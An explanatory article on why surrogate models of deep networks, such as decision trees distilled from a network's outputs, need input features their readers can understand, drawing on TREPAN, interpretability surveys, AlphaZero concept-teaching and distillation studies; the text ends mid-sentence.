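# Why surrogate models of deep networks need input features that people can understand

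## What is a surrogate model of a deep network?

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that someone fits to the outputs of a more complicated model so that people can read it instead. The complicated model is usually a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than on instructions written by a programmer. Such a network may score loan applications well, but nobody can learn from reading those numbers why it rejected an applicant. If a decision tree with five tests on income and debts rejects nearly the same applicants, a person can read it in a minute.

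The idea of a surrogate model predates the current generation of networks. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) used the name rule extraction for the task of producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Surrogates remain a standard kind of after-the-fact explanation. Vidal and Ferry (2026) list them as such in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, and warn that explanations of this sort can mislead and can be manipulated.

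### What the network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers. For a patient the list might hold age, cholesterol level and a 0 or 1 for sex; for a photograph it holds the brightness of every pixel. The numbers pass through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve g:

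activation = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A common choice of g in the 1990s was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and a network with several layers of them is called deep. The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and a final step usually converts the scores into output probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.9 for "disease" and 0.1 for "healthy". The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the gap between the outputs and the correct answers for a set of examples.

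A language network must first convert text into numbers. It stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word, and training adjusts these lists too. Engineers also use "embedding" for the activations of a later layer when these serve as a compact description of a whole sentence or image.

A single unit is not hard to understand. Craven gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, which outputs 1 whenever the total exceeds zero. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the unit outputs 1 whatever the other inputs are. Two more rules (inputs 1, 2 and 3 on; or 1 and 3 on with 5 off) cover the remaining cases in which it outputs 1. Large networks with several layers are harder to understand. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million parameters according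 to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). And once hidden units combine the inputs, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so nobody can work out its contribution by following a single weight.

### Models that people can read

A decision tree is a set of tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a label. Craven illustrates this with an invented tree for heart disease, which first tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram. One result leads to a test of whether cholesterol exceeds 200, another to a test of the patient's sex, and the third directly to a label. The points where the tree applies a test are called internal nodes, and the labeled end points are called leaves.

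A rule list is a column of if-then statements in a fixed order, where the first statement whose condition holds gives the answer. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so the weights show how much each input counts and in which direction. An additive model replaces each of those products with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The predicted risk can then rise with age up to 60 and level off afterwards, and the reader can look at one curve per input.

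All four become harder to understand as they grow. A tree with ten thousand nodes is a poor explanation by most standards. Zhang and colleagues would still call a very deep tree interpretable, even if nobody could work through it in their head, as long as its inputs are interpretable.

### How to fit a surrogate

The recipe for a surrogate of a whole network has four steps.

1. Choose the input features, meaning the variables in which the surrogate's rules will be written. These can be the network's own inputs or other descriptions of the same cases.
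2. Run the network on a collection of inputs and record its outputs. The true labels play no part here.
3. Fit the simple model to the recorded outputs as if they were the truth.
4. Run both models on inputs held back from the fitting, and count how often they agree.

The deep network is called the teacher, and the simple model is called the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The term applies whether the student is a readable model or, as in compression, a smaller or shallower network that engineers want for its speed.

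A surrogate tree is learned from the network's outputs because its purpose is to describe the network, whereas a tree learned directly from the data would describe the data. On some problems networks also predict new cases better than trees do, and a tree that imitates the network may keep some of that advantage. The network can also label any number of generated inputs, which gives the tree more labeled examples than the original data provides.

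The measure in step 4 is fidelity. Write f(x) for the network's prediction on input x and s(x) for the surrogate's. Then, over N held-out inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs where s(x) = f(x)) / N

Accuracy has the same form, with the true label y in place of f(x):

accuracy = (number of inputs where s(x) = y) / N

Suppose a network diagnoses ten patients and gets two wrong. Tree A copies all ten diagnoses, including the errors, so it has 100% fidelity to the network and 80% accuracy. Tree B diagnoses all ten patients correctly. It has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, because it differs from the network on the two patients the network got wrong. A hospital would rather use tree B, but an auditor who wants to know what the network does should read tree A, because tree B does not reproduce the network's errors.

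A surrogate's rate of agreement with the network limits how much their accuracies can differ. If the surrogate agrees with the network on 94% of inputs, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 6 percentage points. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high agreement, because two equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different patients.

A surrogate's measured fidelity also depends on where the test inputs come from. Craven measures fidelity on held-out cases from the real data, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A surrogate can therefore be quite wrong about rare cases and still score well. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, still treat agreement with the network as the way to quantify how faithful a surrogate is.

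### Whole networks, single cases and hidden units

A global surrogate approximates the network on all inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it only near one input. To explain a refused loan, for example, an analyst can vary that applicant's details slightly, record how the network's output changes, and fit a linear model to the results. That model may explain this refusal well but be useless for the next applicant. Zhang and colleagues treat the distinction between global and local as a matter of degree, with explanations for groups of similar inputs in between.

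Methods also differ in whether they look inside the network. Some need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model that accepts queries. Others use the weights to derive rules for each unit, much as in the five-input example above, and then chain the rules together from input to output. (Craven's thesis calls this approach "local", which has nothing to do with neighbourhoods of an input.) Chaining rules works well if every unit is close to an on/off switch. Craven objects that hidden units often use intermediate values, and that the rule sets grow with the size of the network even when the function it computes is no more complicated.

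Building a surrogate without looking inside the network can take a lot of computation if it means searching through possible rules. With n yes/no inputs, there are 3ⁿ conditions of the form "this on, that off", because each input can be on, off or left out of the rule. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion conditions. A method that learns from examples of the network's behaviour avoids checking them one by one.

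### TREPAN, the model case

The best-known early method of this kind is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree and uses the network only as an oracle, which returns the class it assigns to a given input.

TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's prediction. In ordinary tree learning, each test divides the data, so tests low in the tree rest on only a handful of examples. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating more cases. For example, at a node reached only by women with normal electrocardiograms, it draws random feature values that meet those two constraints and has the network label the resulting cases. In the original experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before choosing each test. It draws each feature's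 value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data. As Craven acknowledges, this ignores dependencies between features, so some generated patients may be unlike any real one. A later version reduces the problem by re-estimating the distributions at some nodes.

Next comes the choice of which node to expand. Most tree learners follow one branch to its end before turning to another. TREPAN goes wherever the tree has most to gain in fidelity, and scores each node n by

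f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. If 40% of cases reach a node and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, the node scores 0.02. If 10% of cases reach another node and the tree agrees on 60% of them, that node scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. If the user stops the program early, the nodes already in the tree are the ones that had the most potential to improve its agreement with the network.

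A test can combine several conditions. An "m of n" test lists n conditions and succeeds when at least m of them hold. For instance, 2-of-{a, not b, c} succeeds if a holds and b does not, if a and c hold, or if c holds and b does not. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the classes, then adds others one at a time as long as the separation improves. With each addition, it either keeps m the same or raises it by one. An m-of-n test is much shorter than a list of the separate combinations. One tree in Craven's thesis imitates a network that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives. It opens with a 3-of-6 test on named votes, including votes on the MX missile and education spending, which would otherwise need twenty rules.

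TREPAN makes a node a leaf once it has enough cases to establish with high confidence that the network gives nearly all inputs reaching that node the same class. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit set by the user. The experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at a leaf get the same class, and limited the tree to 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four data sets, one of which recorded 13 features for each of 303 heart patients from Cleveland. The networks were small by later standards, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. On patients held back from training, the networks were right 84.5% of the time and the TREPAN trees 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the data. The fidelity of the TREPAN trees was 94.1%, so tree and network disagreed on about 18 of the 303 patients.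 There were only two possible diagnoses, so one of the two was right in each disagreement, and the accuracy figures imply that the network was right in about 13 cases and the tree in about 5. The TREPAN trees were also smaller than C4.5's, with an average of 11.8 internal nodes against 17.5.

The result was weaker on promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. There the trees matched the networks' predictions 85.7% of the time (their fidelity), less often than they matched the correct labels (their accuracy, 87.6%).

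A surrogate must agree with the network and be understandable to people. Craven and Shavlik measured agreement directly. Because comprehensibility is hard to measure, they counted the nodes and symbols in each tree instead of having doctors read the trees. These counts would have been the same if the variables had been called x₁ to x₁₃, but the variables had names that cardiologists use every day, such as chest pain type, exercise-induced angina and the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy. In one heart-disease tree in Craven's thesis, raised fasting blood sugar counts towards classifying a patient as healthy. A physician would want to question that, and can do so only because the condition refers to blood sugar by name.

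## Why must the surrogate's inputs mean something to its reader?

A physician can dispute the blood-sugar condition in Craven's heart-disease tree because she knows what blood sugar is. Many deep networks take inputs such as the brightness of single pixels or the coordinates of a word's embedding, and nobody could dispute a condition on those in the same way. A decision tree can test those numbers as easily as blood sugar, and it may agree with the network most of the time. The argument that such a tree still explains very little has four steps.

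1. A surrogate has two parts. One part, φ, turns an input x into a list of features, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x)). The other part, h, is a simple rule that takes this list, so the surrogate's output is s(x) = h(φ(x)).
2. The explanation is h, written in terms of the features. An example is "if φ₃ exceeds 0.5 and φ₈ does not exceed 2, refuse".
3. To learn from this condition what the network responds to, a reader must know what in the world makes φ₃ exceed 0.5.
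4. A reader who does not know that has learned only the shape of h: how many tests it has, in what order, and which answers lead to which output.

Steps 1 and 2 are definitions, and step 4 follows from step 3, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 3. That step asks for less than it may seem to. The reader need not know how a program computes φ₃. If φ₃ records whether the person in a photograph has a beard, the computation from pixels may be very complicated, but readers know what a beard is and can judge whether beards should affect the decision. (They do have to trust the program to detect beards.)

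When a feature means nothing to the reader, a rule may be short only because the complexity has moved from the surrogate h into the feature map φ. In the extreme case, φ₁ is the network's own score for "refuse". The tree "if φ₁ exceeds 0.5, refuse" then has one test and 100% fidelity, but it only repeats the network's decision. A reader who sees the feature labeled x₁ cannot tell this tree from an informative one.

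In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) states that distilling a network into an interpretable surrogate requires symbolic inputs, such as colour or age. Images do not come in that form, so the review covers small classifiers that detect human concepts in a network's activations. The classifiers' outputs can then serve as the surrogate's inputs. Local surrogates, such as those that the program LIME fits around a single input, also need symbolic inputs.

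Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, arrived at a similar condition by separating three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution. Lipton notes that decomposability requires inputs that are "individually interpretable", which disqualifies some models with anonymous or highly engineered features.

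He also warns against accepting this notion blindly. A linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader can fully understand an input such as vaccination and still draw the wrong conclusion from its weight.

Researchers still use Lipton's scheme, but they have found it easier to check a model's size than the meaning of its inputs. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats that every input of a decomposable model must be readily interpretable, and treats simulatability as a stricter standard that includes decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no prescribed way to measure decomposability, and instead scored people's answers to questions about how a formula behaves as one of its variables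 changes. People can answer these questions correctly without knowing what the variable stands for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which also does not change what the trees' tests refer to.

### A loan tree without its names

A surrogate might imitate a bank's network with three tests on a loan applicant. The table shows such a surrogate twice. The right-hand column omits the names and gives the two continuous quantities in standardised units. Engineers often standardise quantities before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average income is £48,000 and the standard deviation is £30,000, an income of £30,000 becomes −0.6.

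| Test | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do debt payments exceed 40% of income? If so, refuse. If not, go to test 2. | Is x₇ above 1.0? If so, refuse. If not, go to test 2. |
| 2 | Did the applicant miss a payment in the past year? If not, approve. If so, go to test 3. | Is x₂ equal to 1? If not, approve. If so, go to test 3. |
| 3 | Is income below £30,000? If so, refuse. If not, approve. | Is x₁₁ below −0.6? If so, refuse. If not, approve. |

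The two trees give the same answer for every applicant, so they have the same fidelity, and both have three tests and four leaves. But an applicant with a missed payment and an income of £28,000 can see from the first tree that another £2,000 a year would change the answer, and a regulator can ask whether one missed payment should count for so much. From the second tree they can learn only how the tests are arranged, for example that a high x₇ is enough for a refusal and that x₁₁ matters only when x₂ equals 1.

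Neither fidelity nor size reflects this loss, or the harm from false names, because neither is calculated from the names. If a clerk mislabels x₂ as "owns a car", the tree agrees with the network exactly as often as before, but its second test is now misleading to everyone who reads it.

A bank can restore the names because somebody wrote down what each column of its data means. But training determined what coordinate 512 of an embedding responds to, and nobody wrote down what that is.

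### The same rule on turned axes

A surrogate can lose something else besides names. Suppose a network answers yes exactly when two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are both positive. A tree can copy it with two tests, x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0. Now describe the same cases on axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Solving for the old variables gives x₁ = (u + v)/√2 and x₂ = (u − v)/√2. So x₁ is positive when u > −v, and x₂ is positive when u > v. Both conditions hold exactly when

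u > |v|

where |v| is the size of v without its sign. The formula is short, but an ordinary decision tree cannot express it. Each test in such a tree compares one variable with a constant, which cuts the plane along a horizontal or vertical line. After any finite number of cuts, every leaf covers a rectangular region with sides parallel to the axes. The border of u > |v| consists of two diagonal lines, and a tree can only follow those with a staircase.

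The number of tests the tree needs depends on the fidelity the user wants. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over the square where u and v both lie between −1 and 1. The single test u > 0.5 agrees with the rule on 87.5% of them. A tree can do better by dividing the range of u from 0 to 1 into m equal strips and, within each strip, answering yes when |v| is smaller than the value of u at the strip's midpoint. This takes 3m tests and gets 1/(8m) of the cases wrong. With 13 strips, the tree has 39 tests and a fidelity of 99%. Halving the error requires twice as many strips, and no finite tree reaches 100%.

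The turn destroys no information, because anyone who has u and v can work out x₁ and x₂. It also leaves the distances between cases unchanged, and a network can undo it in its first layer of weights. So there is no obvious reason for a network's internal numbers to line up with the axes that would keep a tree short.

A tree can lose its feature names and its compactness separately. The anonymous loan tree is as short as the original. In the turned example, x₁ could be standardised income and x₂ standardised savings, so that u measures the applicant's overall means and v measures how far they lean towards income over savings. A loan officer could understand both quantities but would still face 39 tests. In Lipton's terms, the anonymous tree is no longer decomposable, while the turned tree is less simulatable.

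They also need different repairs. A list of what the variables mean restores the names, but restoring compactness requires better axes or more complicated tests in h. If a test can combine variables, two tests, u + v > 0 and u − v > 0, are again enough to state the rule exactly. But with a thousand coordinates, each such test could need a thousand weights, and h would no longer be simple.

### Interpretable to whom?

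A feature is interpretable if the intended reader can connect its values to something in the world. A feature that is clear to one reader may baffle another. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with projects in five fields where people without training in machine learning had to use a model's predictions.

In one child welfare project, screeners had to decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse, with the help of a model that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. The model was a lasso regression, a kind of linear model, with more than 400 hand-built features drawn from demographic data, criminal records and past referrals. In a series of user studies, the researchers showed screeners how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type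 of explanation. Screeners stumbled over wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" and could not see what food aid had to do with risk. One expert objected that the score fell substantially when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not imagine how missing dates would be protective.

The case is useful because it rules out poor fidelity as the cause. The screeners were looking at the working model itself, not an imperfect surrogate. The model was also of a type that researchers routinely call interpretable, and its features had English names.

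Experts in other fields had different complaints. Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, examined predictions of complications after heart surgery and found some summary features, such as a patient's mean heart rate, harder to interpret than the original signal. Security analysts looking for compromised computers preferred the relevant lines of the network logs to features that counted failed requests, because the logs showed the domains they had to investigate. Satellite engineers wanted to know which readings were real and which a program had filled in. These lessons come from a few applied projects, all of which used tables or time series. Zytek and colleagues left out images and text, which they said need their own discussion.

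They also searched 19 leading conferences and journals to see how other researchers use the term. They found 106 papers since 2015 that combined machine learning with "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. Only 30 offered even a brief definition or measure. Of the 49 that claimed to produce interpretable features, 18 gave a concrete definition. Seven papers defined interpretable features as those that people had selected or engineered, or ones similar to them. The child-welfare features would have met that definition. Only one paper measured the interpretability of features directly with users.

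In place of one label, Zytek and colleagues propose a list of properties. The table gives those that bear most on a reader's understanding.

| Property | What it requires | Example with the property | Example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The name uses words or codes that users know | Age | x12; M_miss_DOB |
| Human-worded | The wording is what users would find natural | Gender: male | Gender is male: true |
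| Understandable | The feature refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Colour, for a car's top speed |
| Trackable | Users can trace the value to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the pulse record | A filled-in value that looks like a real reading |
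| Simulatable | Users could recompute the value from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | "Test grade over time" |

Properties that help a model can conflict with those that help a reader. In the car example, the engineered feature x12 predicts top speed and has the format the model needs, but it is not readable. Features from principal component analysis, a standard way to compress many variables into a few weighted sums, are also unreadable unless someone explains which variables went into them. Standardising a feature makes it less understandable, as in the loan tree. Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing such steps before showing an explanation to anyone.

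A hospital visit produces a set of diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. One established method, ICD2Vec, represents each code as 1,024 numbers and describes the visit by averaging these across its codes. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) argue that even a simple model built on such numbers is hard to explain, and propose features that correspond to recognised groups of diagnoses. Their method compares each of a patient's codes with a typical code from every group, then rescales the similarities so that the closest group scores 1 and the most distant scores 0. A group's final value is its highest score across the patient's codes. They report predictions about as good as those from ICD2Vec, so using named inputs need not reduce accuracy much.

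But the names make these values look simpler than they are. A value of 1 for a group of heart diseases means that the group was the closest match for at least one diagnosis. Vatiwutipong and colleagues caution that it is neither the probability of belonging to the group nor a measure of severity. A doctor who sees only the group's name could easily mistake it for either.

Of the properties in the table, a surrogate's features most need to be readable and understandable, because otherwise readers cannot tell what a condition refers to. Being "meaningful" to experts matters less. If a network lowers its risk estimate when dates of birth are missing, an auditor needs to see that, however absurd it looks. Removing every feature that experts consider irrelevant would make the surrogate more convincing, but it could hide the behaviour the auditor most needs to know about.

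Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that explanations in terms of anything other than the model's actual features may have lower fidelity, and that a developer can choose readable features that conceal what the model does. Their example is a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and gives Black people higher risk scores because of their race. If the developer includes race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", the explanation is easy to read but hides the effect of race.

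### Can readers learn new concepts?

Readers can learn new concepts, as they do with diastolic blood pressure, but the argument so far has treated their vocabulary as fixed. A network may use features that people could learn to recognise but have no word for yet. On this view, limiting surrogates to familiar inputs is a mistake, because a surrogate written in familiar terms must leave out anything the network relies on that people have no concept for.

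*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes this case for language models. It assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, and proposes new words, or neologisms, for both human and machine concepts. Familiar words can mislead, as when researchers used the name "sentiment neuron" for a hidden unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit a new name, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

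Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything new in a longer phrase made of existing words, but argue that such phrases are too cumbersome to use or to combine with other words. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned a courthouse or a houseboat. Hewitt and colleagues also disagree that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. They expect the concepts to diverge once systems surpass people, because such systems will do things that people do not know how to do.

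The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with a preferred and a rejected response, and training makes the preferred response more likely.

The researchers tried it on Gemma, an open language model from Google. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Many of Gemma's answers to the test instructions then met these limits, whereas none did without the new word. The researchers tested another word, meant to produce varied answers, by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten tries. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance.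 The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

Both words teach human concepts to a model, whereas a surrogate's reader has to learn the model's concepts. Only one of the experiments addresses that. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and graded them, and the researchers trained a word to stand for Gemma's own concept of a good answer. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good". On average, it graded "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and "not good" answers 3.2. A person might guess from such examples that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people learned the concept.

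A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), includes concepts such as flattery, refusal and single-sentence answers. Its sample responses came from plain English instructions like "Be as concise as possible", so these concepts already had an English description.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. If the bank calls x₇ "blick", applicants know no more than before. Evidence that people can learn what an unfamiliar feature stands for would count against step 3 of the argument.

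### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence of this kind comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the line of play it preferred, z⁺, with those along inferior lines, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations that separates the two at every step t:

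make the sum of |vᵢ| as small as possible, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

Here v·z is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, so it measures how strongly the activations point along v. Minimising the sum of |vᵢ| favours directions that involve few hidden units. If the preferred line avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed.

This procedure yields many candidates, most of which the researchers discarded. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could describe them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

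Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world title holders: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw labels for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

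| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. That looks too small if it refers to the spread across the 13 concepts, because whole-number changes with this many rises, ties and falls would give a standard error of at least 0.3.

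In one example of what the players had to learn, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where an enemy pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the natural square. The detour, which looks pointless, draws the pawn forward and weakens the enemy king, making a later queen sacrifice sound. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a player who, before any teaching, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but afterwards missed the move in a new puzzle on the same concept.

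Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group, such as grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, could have tested whether they had. The researchers ran this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned considerably less from random positions, but they report no such comparison for people.

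Even so, the study weakens the claim that a surrogate's inputs must already have names. The researchers struggled to say what the concepts were. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warned that such labels oversimplify. If the players learned the concepts, they did so from examples. Step 3 should therefore require only that the reader knows what a feature responds to or can learn it.

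That condition is still hard to meet. The learners were among the best chess players in the world, and each studied at most four concepts, whereas the child-welfare model had more than 400 features. The researchers could also discard concepts that were hard to teach, but someone building a surrogate has to include everything the network's output depends on, even if it is hard to teach.

To apply a surrogate's rule, such as "if concept 7 is strong, move the pieces to the queenside", a person also has to recognise whether concept 7 is strong in a given position. The study tested whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move, not whether they had this skill. They might find the move without recognising the concept, or recognise the concept and still miss the move. Several mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

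Teaching readers what the inputs mean also doesn't make the surrogate more compact. A loan officer who has learned exactly what u and v mean still needs 39 tests to reach 99% fidelity.

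## Does extraction work when the inputs already have meaning?

If surrogates fail because their inputs are unreadable, they should do well when every input has a name that readers know. Researchers can test this with tables of medical and financial records, and with some physics experiments, where the variables are positions, masses and charges.

### Trees from named columns

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, grew trees much as TREPAN does. To generate extra cases, their program describes the training data as overlapping clusters and draws whole cases from them, whereas TREPAN draws each feature separately. The generated patients therefore keep some of the links between features.

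Fidelity here is the F1 score, a kind of average of the share of the tree's positive cases that the network also classifies as positive and the share of the network's positive cases that the tree also classifies as positive. A score of 1 is perfect agreement. The table compares the results for three networks trained on medical data with those for CART, a standard tree-learning program.

| Data set | Features | Network's accuracy (F1) | Fidelity of extracted tree (F1) | Fidelity of CART tree (F1) |
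|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 32 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 34 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 9 | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees agree closely with two of the networks and less well with the third, whose data set had only 97 patients.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could use such a tree. They extracted this one from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) rather than a network. The forest predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and the extracted tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves). They showed the tree to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, along with a shorter rule list fitted to the same forest. The students answered questions about the tree more accurately. On a question about which parts of the model mattered for patients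 on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rule list. Four questions could also be checked against the forest. The tree's answers were true of the forest on all four, and the rule list's were true on three.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with a fungal nail infection, or one of several other minor complaints, as low risk. A physician knew of no link between these complaints and diabetes, and suggested that they marked patients who had recently seen a doctor and received preventive advice. The data supported this, since patients in that group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that followed the forest would have withheld prevention from people who needed it. The physician could spot the problem because the tree's test used a nail infection, a condition doctors understand. A ranking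 of features would have missed it, because none of the features involved was among the forest's 40 most influential by a standard measure.

The study did not measure how much the names contributed, because nobody saw the tree without them. The forest was also a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24. Finally, the extraction could have produced a different tree. When the researchers repeated it with 20,000 generated cases per node, two trees extracted from the same forest shared on average only 67% of their tests.

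### Curves from named columns

An additive surrogate has one curve per column, which the reader can inspect. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fitted such surrogates to the raw scores of networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. The table shows the results for surrogates whose curves consist of small trees. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error, so lower is better. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

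| Data set | Measure of accuracy | Network | Additive student | Typical gap between student and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | RMSE | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | AUC | 94.1 | 90.8 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 79.4 | 79.4 | 0.15 |

(The gaps in the last three rows are in log-odds, the scale of a classifier's score before it becomes a probability.)

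On pneumonia and credit risk, the student predicts as well as the network, and its predictions stay close to the network's. On bike rentals, the gap between them is more than twice the network's error, even though every column has a plain name. An additive model with one curve per input cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. Tan and colleagues trained a network on artificial data whose target included the product x₁x₂, with x₁ equally likely to be positive or negative. Through this product, a higher x₂ raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. The two effects cancel, so the curve for x₂ looked the same as it did without the product. Someone reading that curve would have misunderstood how the network used x₂, even if they knew exactly what x₂ meant. Adding curves for pairs of inputs lets the student represent such interactions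 but makes it harder to read.

When the curves fit the network well, they can expose its faults. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to make predictions move in only one direction as certain features increase. The network's curves moved in the required direction for 15 of the 16 features. For the sixteenth, the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, the prediction rose where it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then tested the network itself by varying that feature while keeping the others fixed, and found that the prediction rose for 70% of the cases.

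### Searching for formulas

In physics, the usual readable model is an equation. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs, and symbolic distillation applies it to part of a trained network. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present a program that does this in four steps. (This is Elizabeth Tan, while Sarah Tan led the work on additive students.)

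1. Run sample data through the network and record what goes into the chosen component and what comes out.
2. Search for formulas that reproduce the outputs. The search keeps several populations of formulas, copies the better ones, and changes a symbol or swaps parts between two formulas.
3. Keep the most accurate formula found at each length, where length is the number of variables, constants and operations.
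4. Choose one formula from this list. The user can also put it into the network in place of the component and continue training the rest.

For step 4, the program scores each formula by how much it reduces the error for each symbol it adds:

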